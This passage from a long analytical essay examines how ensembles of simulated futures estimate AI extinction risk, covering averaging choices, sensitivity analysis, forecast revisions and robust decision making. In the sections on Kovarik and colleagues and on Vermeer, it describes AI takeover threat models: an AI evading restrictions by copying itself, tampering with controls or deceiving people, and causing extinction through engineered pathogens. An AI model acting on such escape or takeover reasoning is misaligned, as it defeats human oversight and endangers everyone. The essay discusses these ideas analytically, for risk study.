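The same problem appears in the treaty model's finished worlds. The geometric mean of odds for its four parameter sets, weighted by how often they occur, corresponds to a 10.4% probability of extinction. But 1,580 of the 10,000 worlds, or 15.8%, end in extinction. An insurer who set prices by the geometric mean would collect about a third too little.

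One critic described a bet on two coins. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The player wins $80 if both coins land heads and otherwise loses $20. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, with an arithmetic mean of 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. Someone who used the geometric mean of the odds would estimate the chance of winning at 9%, expect to lose about $11 and turn down a good bet.

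Bates replied that there is a reasonable case for either average and expressed only a weak preference for the geometric one. The geometric average has support as a way to combine several people's forecasts on the same question, partly because the difference between 99% and 99.99% confidence affects it a lot but barely changes the arithmetic mean. But the 5,000 products represent different possibilities for the true risk, not forecasts that anybody made. Someone who has to act before learning which is correct faces a risk equal to their arithmetic mean.

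The other part of the reply was that any single average misses the point, because the essay is about the distribution. Bates compares using an average to ordering trousers for the average person, who has slightly fewer than two legs. This is a fair warning against planning only for a medium risk that may not exist in any world, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right probability for someone who needs a single number.

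### Why averages mislead about aliens but not about catastrophe

The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that it should contain other civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. In the paper's simplest example, the probability that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the probability is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10^44.

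When Sandberg and colleagues instead sampled the nine factors from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The average was still 100 civilisations, but a few crowded galaxies raised it, and many others had almost none. The average was therefore a poor guide to their question of whether any civilisations exist.

The 21.45% figure is itself an arithmetic mean of the probabilities that the galaxy is empty, one for each set of factors. In the AI calculation, each product is already the probability of the event in question, so the equivalent step is to take the ordinary average of the products.

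Uncertainty about the six steps doesn't lower this average, because the computer picks the six numbers independently, and the average of the product of independent numbers equals the product of their averages. A reader pointed this out, and the survey data confirmed it. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers gives 9.74%, almost exactly what 5,000 simulations gave. The original 18.7% is higher because it comes from multiplying geometric means of odds, which in this survey were higher than the arithmetic means for the separate steps. The fall from 18.7% to 9.7% therefore comes from changing how the answers to each question are averaged, and the further fall to 1.6% comes from using a geometric mean for the final products.

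The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the lowest and highest 10% of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. A geometric mean is very sensitive to risks near zero, and if one of the 5,000 products were zero, the mean would be zero. Bates avoided this by changing answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%.

### Mixing one person's answers with another's

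Picking each answer from a different person assumes that the six answers are independent. Suppose one expert gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%. Their own estimates of the total risk are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the computer instead picks one of the two experts at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of the resulting combinations are ones that neither expert believes. Someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others, and two experts who disagree this much probably have different pictures of how AI works.

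Bates accepted that this was the strongest objection to the method and replied with two checks. First, the survey answers showed more correlations than chance would produce, but most involved the question about alignment. Second, a version of the model that merged closely related steps, reducing six steps to four, still gave mostly low risks.

The most informative check, which someone suggested, was to multiply each respondent's own six answers together. This gives an arithmetic mean of about 17.3%, compared with 9.6% when the computer mixes answers from different respondents. The geometric mean rises only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates considered an error of this size tolerable when the uncertainty covers several powers of ten. Some respondents skipped questions, so the two methods use slightly different data.

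That is reasonable for showing that low risks are common, but less convincing as a defence of the claim that people had greatly overestimated the total risk. Keeping each person's answers together and taking the arithmetic mean gives a risk of 17.3%, close to the 18.7% from the original multiplication. Some of the correlation between answers may reflect general optimism or pessimism instead of real links between the steps. If so, the best figure from this survey is between 9.6% and 17.3%.

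### Using the distribution to decide what to learn

The risk distribution is still useful after these corrections because it shows where the danger is concentrated. Bates gives the example of a house with a 10% risk of fire each year. A builder tells the owner that a careless electrician wired some houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% risk of fire, and the others have a 1% risk. Because the risk varies between houses, the owner should find out who did the wiring, since the answer might justify replacing it or doing nothing.

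For AI, Bates recommends putting more effort into finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. To see which question would help most, the essay compares the answers used in simulations where the risk was below 3% and in those where it was above 35%. A question is informative if its answers differ greatly between the two groups. Nearly everyone agreed that companies have strong incentives to build AGI, so that question hardly separates the groups. The question of whether AI would grow powerful enough to disempower humanity separates them better. It was also the main difference between the experts, who put the probability at 75.9%, and the respondents as a whole, who put it at 57.0%.

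However, comparing charts by eye doesn't give a definite ranking. The essay's detailed analysis favours the question of whether people could contain a hostile AI, but its summary lists the ease of alignment as the best early sign. The inputs are also opinions, so the comparison shows which disagreement among 42 people most affects the product. Research might settle that disagreement or show that all 42 were wrong.

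The width of the risk distribution also depends on what the analyst counts as a parameter. If the treaty in the treaty model is a chance event instead of a parameter, only two parameter sets remain, with risks of 28% and 3.6%. The overall risk is still 15.8%, but the 40% and 2% risks no longer appear in the results. If every random draw is instead a parameter, each set has a risk of either 0% or 100%. A useful rule is to treat something as a parameter if somebody could learn or choose its value before the decision the ensemble is meant to inform.

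### Which assumption drives the spread?

Analysts can use variance-based sensitivity analysis to calculate how much each assumption matters rather than judge it by eye. The method divides the variance of the results, which is their average squared distance from the mean, among the assumptions. These shares are called Sobol' indices. A large share means that learning the value of that assumption would remove much of the uncertainty.

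How much an assumption explains depends on which uncertainty the analyst wants to reduce. In the treaty model, hard alignment raises the risk of extinction from 3.6% to 28%. The difficulty of alignment explains 11% of the variance in whether a given run ends in extinction, but 75% of the variance in risk across parameter sets.

1. Variance due to alignment. Half of the worlds have an average risk of 28% and the other half 3.6%. Both are 12.2 points from the overall 15.8%, so the variance is 0.122² = 0.014884.

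2. Variance of a single run's ending. Count extinction as 1 and survival as 0. The variance is then P × (1 − P) = 0.158 × 0.842 = 0.133036.

3. Variance of risk across parameter sets. The four risks are 40%, 20%, 4% and 2%. The average of their squared distances from 15.8%, weighted by how often each set occurs, is 0.019716.

4. Shares. Alignment's share of the variance in endings is 0.014884 ÷ 0.133036 = 11%. Its share of the variance in risk is 0.014884 ÷ 0.019716 = 75%.

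The table shows where the rest of the variance comes from.

| Source of variance | Amount | Share of variance in endings | Share of variance in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of alignment | 0.014884 | 11% | 75% |
| Treaty, once the difficulty is known | 0.004832 | 4% | 25% |
| Chance, once both are known | 0.113320 | 85% | not included |
| Total | 0.133036 | 100% | 100% |

Zhu and Sudret (2020), in *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models*, prove that the two shares always rank the assumptions in the same order but measure different things, because they have the same numerator and different denominators. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) adds that an analyst can also calculate the share due to chance, which is the 85% in the table.

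The 11% is the relevant figure for predicting what will happen. A forecaster who knew for certain whether alignment is hard would still face 89% of the original variance, because humanity usually survives in hard worlds and occasionally dies out in easy ones. Knowing about the treaty too would leave 85%. In this model, nobody could reliably predict extinction from the parameters, however much research they did.

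The 75% figure suits someone who wants to know how large the risk is. Two advisers who disagree about whether to spend heavily on safety usually disagree about p(θ), and finding out whether alignment is hard would settle most of that disagreement. The figure is also better for deciding which assumption to study first, provided the analyst remembers that it leaves out chance completely. A report that said only "alignment explains 75% of the uncertainty" would lead readers to think that answering this one question would almost tell us whether humanity survives.

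Extinction is nearly eight times as likely when alignment is hard, but the difficulty of alignment explains only 11% of the variance in outcomes. This is because most of the variance comes from chance when an outcome is possible but far from certain.

Estimating the risks from too few runs mixes the two figures. With a single run per parameter set, each estimated risk is 0% or 100%, and alignment appears to explain 11% of the variance in risk. This share rises to 48% with ten runs and 71% with a hundred, and it approaches the true 75% only with very many runs. An analyst can avoid this error by subtracting the expected contribution of chance, which is 0.11332 divided by the number of runs per set, from the variance of the estimated risks.

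### Shares that depend on the order and on the inputs

On its own, the treaty explains only 0.03% of the variance in risk, because filtering for it barely changes the average risk. But once the analyst knows how hard alignment is, the treaty explains all the remaining variance, which is 25% of the total.

The order therefore affects the result. If the analyst starts with alignment, alignment gets 75% and the treaty gets 25%, but if the analyst starts with the treaty, the treaty gets 0.03% and alignment gets the rest. Zhu and Sudret avoid this problem by assuming the inputs are independent, which is common in engineering but unrealistic for AI futures, where many assumptions share causes.

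The shares are easier to interpret when the inputs are independent. Suppose governments sign a treaty in 40% of worlds whether alignment is hard or easy. Alignment then explains 81% of the variance in risk by itself, and the treaty explains 11%. The remaining 8% comes from their interaction, because a treaty prevents far more extinctions in hard worlds than in easy ones. Analysts usually report a first-order index for each assumption, which measures its separate effect (11% for the treaty), and a total index, which adds all its interactions (19%). An assumption with a low first-order index and a high total index matters mainly in combination with others, so an analyst who fixes it to simplify the model may remove the most dangerous worlds.

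The ranking can also depend on which result the analyst measures. Zhu and Sudret give an example in which one input determines the average result and another determines only how unpredictable the result is. They conclude that asking which input has the strongest effect is too vague until the analyst says what the effect is on. In an ensemble of AI futures, the assumption that explains most of the variance in extinction risk may explain little of the variance in bad outcomes. In the treaty model, the chance of a bad outcome averages 30% in hard worlds and 32.4% in easy ones, and the difficulty of alignment explains only about 5% of the variance in that chance.

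Finally, the shares of variance depend on how uncertain the analyst was initially. If alignment were hard in 95% of worlds instead of 50%, its share of the variance in extinction risk would fall from 75% to 24%. Hard alignment would be just as dangerous, but there would be less uncertainty about whether alignment is hard. Two analysts can therefore use the same equations and disagree about which question deserves more research, and each can be right given their starting beliefs.

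## How far the results can be trusted

Nobody can test whether forecasts of human extinction are well calibrated, as they can with weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on about 30 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. Human extinction has never happened, can happen only once, and would leave no one to check the forecast.

Human survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about which ensemble is more accurate. Suppose one ensemble gives a 10% risk of extinction by 2100 and another gives 1%. The probability of survival is then 90% under the first and 99% under the second, so survival would favour the second by a factor of only 1.1. Someone who had found the two equally credible would raise their confidence in the second from 50% to about 52%.

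Analysts therefore have to test other parts of the ensemble. They can measure an intermediate step, such as how much AI speeds up AI research. They can backtest a model by withholding recent data and checking whether the model reproduces them. They can also publish near-term predictions and check them later. A failed test shows that something in the ensemble is wrong, but a passed test is harder to interpret because models with very different long-term outcomes can make similar predictions for next year.

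The AI Futures Project's forecasts are a good test case because the team has published dated versions and explained most of its revisions.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The models released with *AI 2027* in April 2025 gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a "superhuman coder", while Lifland's own median was 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The post suggests reading the story as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

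| Date | Change in the forecast | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later | Structure: a new treatment of how AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding |
| April and August 2026 | Shorter in April, then slightly shorter again in August | In August, new kinds of data, adjusted parameters and some structural changes |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Data: METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic |

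In December 2025 the team wrote that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. In November 2026 it kept the model's equations and changed the forecast by filtering the runs. Zvi quotes Lifland saying that his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027.

The dates in this series don't all refer to the same thing. A superhuman coder is a somewhat stronger system than the later Automated Coder, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is stronger than both. The assumptions behind the forecasts also changed. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some members had explicitly assumed the opposite. The team then decided that all its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who compares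 the August dates with the December ones may therefore be comparing forecasts that fix this assumption with forecasts that only partly fix it.

### titotal's critique and the replies

The most detailed outside review of the 2025 timelines model came from a computational physicist, blogging as titotal, who read both the code and the description. titotal objected more to the model's structure than to its parameter values, found that it had been tested very little against data, and reported that the description misrepresented the code in places.

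One of the smaller complaints is that the simulations in effect treated an uncertain starting point as fixed. Every run began with a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements had clear error bars.

The larger complaint is that infinitely many curves fit the forecasters' description of "superexponential" growth. They put roughly 40% on exponential growth of the time horizon and 40% on superexponential growth, which only means growth faster than exponential. titotal drew two such curves, each with three fitted parameters, that both match the data very closely. One predicts an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicts a horizon of a few months.

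The assumed shape of the growth curve can outweigh the data. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at 15 minutes or at one second, so the measured horizon of today's AI has no effect on that date.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He accepted some points and promised to change the description, but disagreed with titotal about method. In June 2025 he released a revised model, which titotal thought dealt with some of the objections but not most. Another objection was that METR's tasks are tidier than real research. One reply in the discussion was that the forecast had already tried to allow for this gap, and that only a system able to handle messy, open-ended work would count as a superhuman coder.

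One sympathetic reader of the critique described the model as a formal statement of what its makers already believed. The reader thought such a statement was useful but wouldn't persuade anyone who rejected the premises. This seems right, and it matches Bankes's view that an exploratory model is one step in an argument.

The December 2025 model did not persuade titotal, who took a quick look and saw no attempt to validate it against actual data. titotal also pointed out that METR's plain exponential had held up for nearly a year, while the superexponential prediction had not. The model's results still depended heavily on the choice of curve. When another reader switched it to steady exponential growth, the forecast date for the Automated Coder was 2042. Kokotajlo had made the same switch with his own settings and got 2034.

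### Three methods that agreed

In August 2026 the team partly conceded the point about curves. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two huge weaknesses of the time-horizon method: people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, and nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full coding automation. The team added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

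The simple version of the uplift method can be worked out by hand. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If full automation requires an uplift of 32, the date is less than four months later. But if the current uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the growth takes 8.9 doublings and the date moves to 2030.

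This is an improvement because the result depends mainly on two quantities that people can try to measure now, and much less on a threshold that nobody has observed.

All three methods gave similar dates, but the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that these people might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters, and all three methods fed into the same larger model. The agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, because he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied. Less than three months later, the whole team moved to earlier dates.

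### Did the earlier ranges contain the later estimates?

Lifland's final distribution in December 2025 gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between mid-2027 and 2085. The new estimate is either barely inside that range of almost 58 years or outside it. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to be able to do all the coding, so it can't arrive before an Automated Coder does. If it arrives late in 2027, the Automated Coder could still fall just inside the range, but if it arrives in February 2027, the median of the filtered runs, the Automated Coder must have arrived before the range begins.

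The original medians of 2027 to 2028 now look better than their replacements, but they may have been right for the wrong reasons. In both December and August, Lifland wrote that his personal median of 2030 looked more accurate than the first model's output of December 2028. By November his view had changed again. None of the AI systems being forecast exists yet, so the forecasts can only be compared with each other. That comparison can show that the team was surprised, but not which date was correct.

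As recently as August, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one the team inferred from METR's report, even with Kokotajlo's settings. A team that tracks 25 unrelated quantities should expect about one surprise of that size even if its model is perfect. But this quantity is central to the model, so failing to predict it should reduce confidence in the model's structure as well as shift its parameters.

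Suppose an analyst was 80% sure of the model and thinks that, if its structure is wrong, a speed-up this large had a 30% chance. Both figures are invented. The analyst's confidence in the model should then fall to about 35%:

(0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.35

Filtering selects the parameter values that best explain the surprise, but it treats the equations as certain. The team looked for structural mistakes separately.

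### The measurement behind the November forecast

Most forecasters did not predict the speed-up. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Zvi had expected the speed-up, and still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

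An unexpected measurement can also be wrong. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes that METR relied on Anthropic's internal index of AI ability instead of the better-known public one. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also concluded that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted key evidence. It also controlled METR's access, which some critics say limits how well METR can act as a check, according to Mother Jones.

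Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first accepted METR's findings but now argues that METR did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli estimates that if this compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. Dividing METR's total of 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for everything else, which is below the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used as its filter.

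Tadepalli also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff put the speed-up of their own work as high as 12 times in October 2026. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing the latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. It still shows that the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked.

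His most important objection is that METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, but not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. Many sceptics dispute that second step because data from other fields may be slow to collect. The AI Futures Model treats it as one more milestone on the same path, and even a perfect measurement of the research speedup would not test it.

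### Scoring a scenario against events

*AI 2027* makes many predictions for specific dates, so its writers could grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of change in each quantity with the pace in the story. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how they combine the results, since averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. With more data, they raised the overall estimate to about 75% in July and to a range of 70–90% in August.

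An overall score can hide the most important failure. Second Thoughts, a site that covers AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. On the team's own estimate, AI's effect on research speed was only 17% of what the story had predicted for that date. A reply pointed to revenue, which had since overtaken the prediction. The AI Futures Project attributed the 17% partly to having lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping research when the story began.

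In November the same team calculated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the story. Some of this swing may be real, but some must reflect how hard it is to measure the speed-up, on which the model's feedback depends. Naam used different data in the same month and reached the opposite conclusion. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than either the story or METR's trend implied.

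Forecasters also do better in some fields than in others. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly did not, except for the one about export controls on chips. *AI 2027* shows some of the same pattern. Its prediction that China's best models would be six months behind was about right. It also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but its writers saw no sign of this in August 2026.

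In an ensemble sorted by end state, whether a world ends well depends on treaties, elections, wars and company decisions at least as much as on the speed of research, and forecasters have predicted such political and company events worst. A good record of predicting benchmark results therefore gives little support to an estimate of the share of sampled worlds that end in extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. An analyst who takes input distributions from such a panel should probably allow for faster progress than the panel expects, at least on benchmarks. The finding doesn't show whether the same experts overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

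### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Structural uncertainty would be easier to measure if analysts could draw models at random from all the reasonable ones, as they draw parameter values. The spread of the results would then show how much the choice of model matters. Even climate scientists, who have dozens of models, can't do this. They use an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning the models that research centres happen to have built and submitted.

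Climate modelling centres borrow one another's code, represent clouds in similar ways and compare their results with the same observations, so their models can share mistakes that averaging doesn't remove. Pennell and Reichler estimated in 2011 that a collection of 24 climate models was equivalent to only about eight independent ones.

There are fewer models of AI progress, and they are even more closely related because several extend or simplify another. Agreement among them is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

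Cotra's and Davidson's models both used estimates of algorithmic progress that were much too low. Cotra based hers mainly on one paper about progress on a single task, according to a retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Anyone who took the models' agreement as confirmation was in effect counting that paper twice.

The practical way to show how much the results depend on the model is to build deliberately different models and report each one's results separately. Suppose three models put the risk of extinction at 5%, 15% and 40%, each with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Their average is 20%, with a standard error of about 0.2 points by the usual formula. That standard error covers only the uncertainty from random sampling. Readers also need to know that the estimate ranges from 5% to 40% depending on the model, and that a fourth model could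 fall outside this range.

### Pindyck's charge of false precision

The economist Robert Pindyck made a harsher criticism in 2013 of integrated assessment models, which combine climate and economics to put a dollar value on the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. He argued that modellers choose some of the most influential inputs arbitrarily, that their equations for damage have almost no basis in theory or data, and that the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which matters most. In his view, the models give a false impression of knowledge and precision.

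His criticism applies at least as well to AI ensembles. The table that converts a history of AI progress into good, bad and extinct worlds is based on even less data than an equation for climate damage. If an analyst guesses that extinction follows in 40% of fast worlds, adding a thousand lines of code to the model doesn't make that guess better founded, and may make it harder to find.

Defenders of modelling, including the AI Futures Project, answer that everyone with a view on AI risk is using some model, and that a model kept in the head is worse because nobody can inspect it. titotal's review supports this argument, since an outsider could find the fixed 15 minutes and the curves' odd behaviour only because the team had published its code.

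Pindyck preferred rough, openly subjective estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do, and he also didn't want policymakers to rely on hidden models. The disagreement is therefore about how complex a model to build around such estimates. Extra parts are worth adding when they represent something people can measure or change a decision. By that standard, METR's version with eight parameters has an advantage over the full model with 33, and the invented treaty model helps explain a method but provides no evidence about the world.

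### Could any model test the case for extinction?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a model would have to contain before it could inform the debate. They give the example of an argument that a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test this argument, however accurate it is otherwise.

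They consider the claim that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would result in human extinction, but they take no position on whether it is true. The supporting argument is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a faulty goal has reasons to take the environment apart for resources, that people depend on that environment, and that a powerful enough AI can get around any restrictions. Each step of the argument sets a condition that the model must meet.

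1. The things people care about can't be basic elements. A model in which an AI chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm" is uninformative.
2. The AI must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
3. Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
4. The AI must have at least one way around its restrictions, such as acting through other people, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or exploiting something its designers didn't know.

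The modellers must also have tried to represent reality, and a rigorous analysis requires that experts can find a strategy for the AI and prove that it is close to the best. The real world meets every condition except this last one. Simple games allow such a proof but fail other conditions. Experiments don't solve the problem, because they might require building the dangerous systems. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger of extinction by AI, even if it exists.

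Most ensembles fail the first condition. In a probability tree, an analyst enters a 50% chance that humanity dies out after losing control, and "extinction" is just the label on that branch. So running the tree can't provide evidence about whether loss of control leads to extinction.

Researchers can divide the question among several models, and Kovarik and colleagues themselves suggest using smaller models to study separate parts of it. For example, researchers can test whether today's systems evade restrictions without simulating the end of the world. A model too complex for proofs may still be useful for experiments. Kovarik and colleagues' claim also concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable, so it doesn't settle what a very capable but limited system would do. Researchers can treat a disputed link as a fixed assumption in an ensemble and work out what follows, as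 long as they don't present the result as evidence for the link.

### Vermeer: extinction is hard to achieve

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer writes that he, together with an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could physically succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

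They found that nuclear war would probably not drive humanity extinct, even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads were used, because there are too many people spread too widely. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave over 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand people could eventually repopulate the planet. But a combination of engineered pathogens could plausibly come close to killing everyone, if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

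To cause human extinction, an AI would need to adopt it as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but is not absurd to consider. He supports investment in safety research and opposes shutting AI down, because people would lose its benefits.

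The physical limits he describes are a good reason not to treat every loss of control as extinction in an ensemble. They do less to show that the future is safe, because a world with 800,000 survivors under an AI's control would still be a bad outcome. The team also examined three known threats, and a more capable system might find a fourth. Multiplying separate probabilities for the four requirements would understate the risk, because they are not independent and one advance in ability could meet several of them.

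### Véliz: the forecasters are guessing

Carissa Véliz argues that scattered predictions show cluelessness, an objection that would apply to an ensemble's inputs as much as to a single p(doom). She adds in The Irish Times that people's wishes shape their predictions and that some warnings may be partly marketing. She sees the future as something people produce rather than predict, and thinks that panic over forecasts can increase the danger because frightened people may hand power to those who promise safety.

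Wide disagreement is a good reason not to trust any one number, but it doesn't suggest that the risk is low, because someone who knows nothing about a danger can't rule it out. Véliz herself makes a judgement about probability when she concludes that the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth.

Her remark that people produce the future is a better argument against unconditional forecasts than against conditional ones, because an ensemble that compares worlds with and without a treaty treats the treaty as something people can choose. But people's choices can also make a conditional forecast impossible to test. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast together with a call for a pause. If companies respond by pausing, the condition "no deliberate slowdown" will be false, and nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

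### A checklist for a published ensemble

1. Which assumptions are fixed in every world, including those the model simply leaves out? A forecast that assumes no slowdown should mention this beside its headline date.
2. Who chose the input distributions, and had they already seen the results?
3. Has anyone tested the model on data that its makers did not use to build it?
4. What could happen in the next year or two that would count against it, and how likely does the model make that?
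5. How much do the results change with a different structure, such as another growth curve?
6. What turns a course of events into a good, bad or extinct world, and what evidence supports that step?
7. Are the earlier forecasts still available, with the reasons for each revision?
8. Does the stated margin of error cover only the random draws, or also doubts about the inputs and the model?

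## Using an ensemble to choose a policy

A government considering an AI treaty needs to know whether the treaty would be better than the alternatives, and under which assumptions. This is easier to work out than the exact probability of human extinction, because an error that adds the same amount of risk to every option doesn't change their ranking. An ensemble that is too uncertain to serve as a forecast can therefore still help with the decision.

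### Robust decision making step by step

Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed the best-known procedure for this, called robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it fails, rather than settling on a forecast and then looking for the best policy under it, as in a conventional analysis.

1. List the policies. The analyst also defines failure before seeing any results, for example as an extinction risk above 10%.

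2. Run each policy over the same worlds. The analyst sets the policy in every world instead of filtering for worlds that happen to have it, so that all the policies face equally difficult circumstances.

3. Find where each policy fails. A computer searches the failed worlds for conditions that they share and the successful worlds mostly lack.

4. Revise the policies. The analyst adds measures aimed at those conditions and runs the new versions through the same worlds.

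5. Choose signs to watch for. A useful sign is something people can observe early and that shows the world moving towards the conditions in which the policy fails. The plan also specifies what to do if the sign appears.

The analyst repeats the last four steps until further improvements are small or too expensive. The decision-makers then choose among the remaining options, which usually still involve trade-offs.

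### A water plan for southern California

One example comes from water planning. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency serves a dry, fast-growing region east of Los Angeles. Its 2005 plan relied on groundwater, recycled water and imports from other parts of California. Lempert and David Groves, also of RAND, tested the plan under many futures in a computer model of the region's water supply. They published the results in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2010.

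The plan became very expensive when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced water imports more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin. Letting the agency add measures as conditions changed eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. Lempert and Groves also tested a version that expanded groundwater storage and recycling sooner, and added efficiency measures and stormwater capture only if monitoring pointed to a shortage. That version eliminated more than 80% of the high-cost outcomes.

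Most of the improvement therefore came from being able to adjust the plan later. The percentages are shares of the tested futures, so they don't give the probability that the plan will succeed.

The example applies only partly to AI. Hydrologists have long records of rainfall and river flow, and a water shortage develops over years and leaves the agency able to learn from it. An AI catastrophe might come with little warning and leave no chance to try again.

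### Scenario discovery

The search in the third step is called scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Lempert described in 2010. It aims to find a few simple conditions, together called a box, that mark out the failures. The usual algorithm starts with a box that contains every world. It then cuts a thin slice off one end of one parameter's range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining worlds. It repeats this many times and records every box, and the analyst picks one.

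Each box gets two scores:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all worlds inside the box

In the invented treaty model, 1,580 of 10,000 worlds end in extinction. Governments sign a treaty more often in the half of the worlds where alignment is hard.

| Condition | Worlds in the box | Extinct worlds in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
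| None | 10,000 | 1,580 | 100% | 16% |
| No treaty | 6,000 | 960 | 61% | 16% |
| Alignment is hard | 5,000 | 1,400 | 89% | 28% |
| Alignment is hard and there is no treaty | 2,000 | 800 | 51% | 40% |

Alignment is hard in 89% of the worlds that end in extinction (coverage), but only 28% of the worlds where alignment is hard end in extinction (density). Adding "no treaty" as a second condition raises density to 40% but lowers coverage to just over half. The single condition is more useful for finding the main source of danger because its coverage is higher, while the combined condition is more useful for deciding when to take drastic action because its density is higher.

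Density stays low in this model because chance decides many of the endings. If the analyst instead defines failure as an extinction risk above 10%, every hard world fails and every easy world passes, so "alignment is hard" scores 100% on both measures.

Coverage also depends on how the analyst sampled the worlds. If alignment were hard in only 10% of them, the same box would still have a density of 28%, but its coverage would fall from 89% to 46%. So high coverage doesn't show that the condition is likely in reality.

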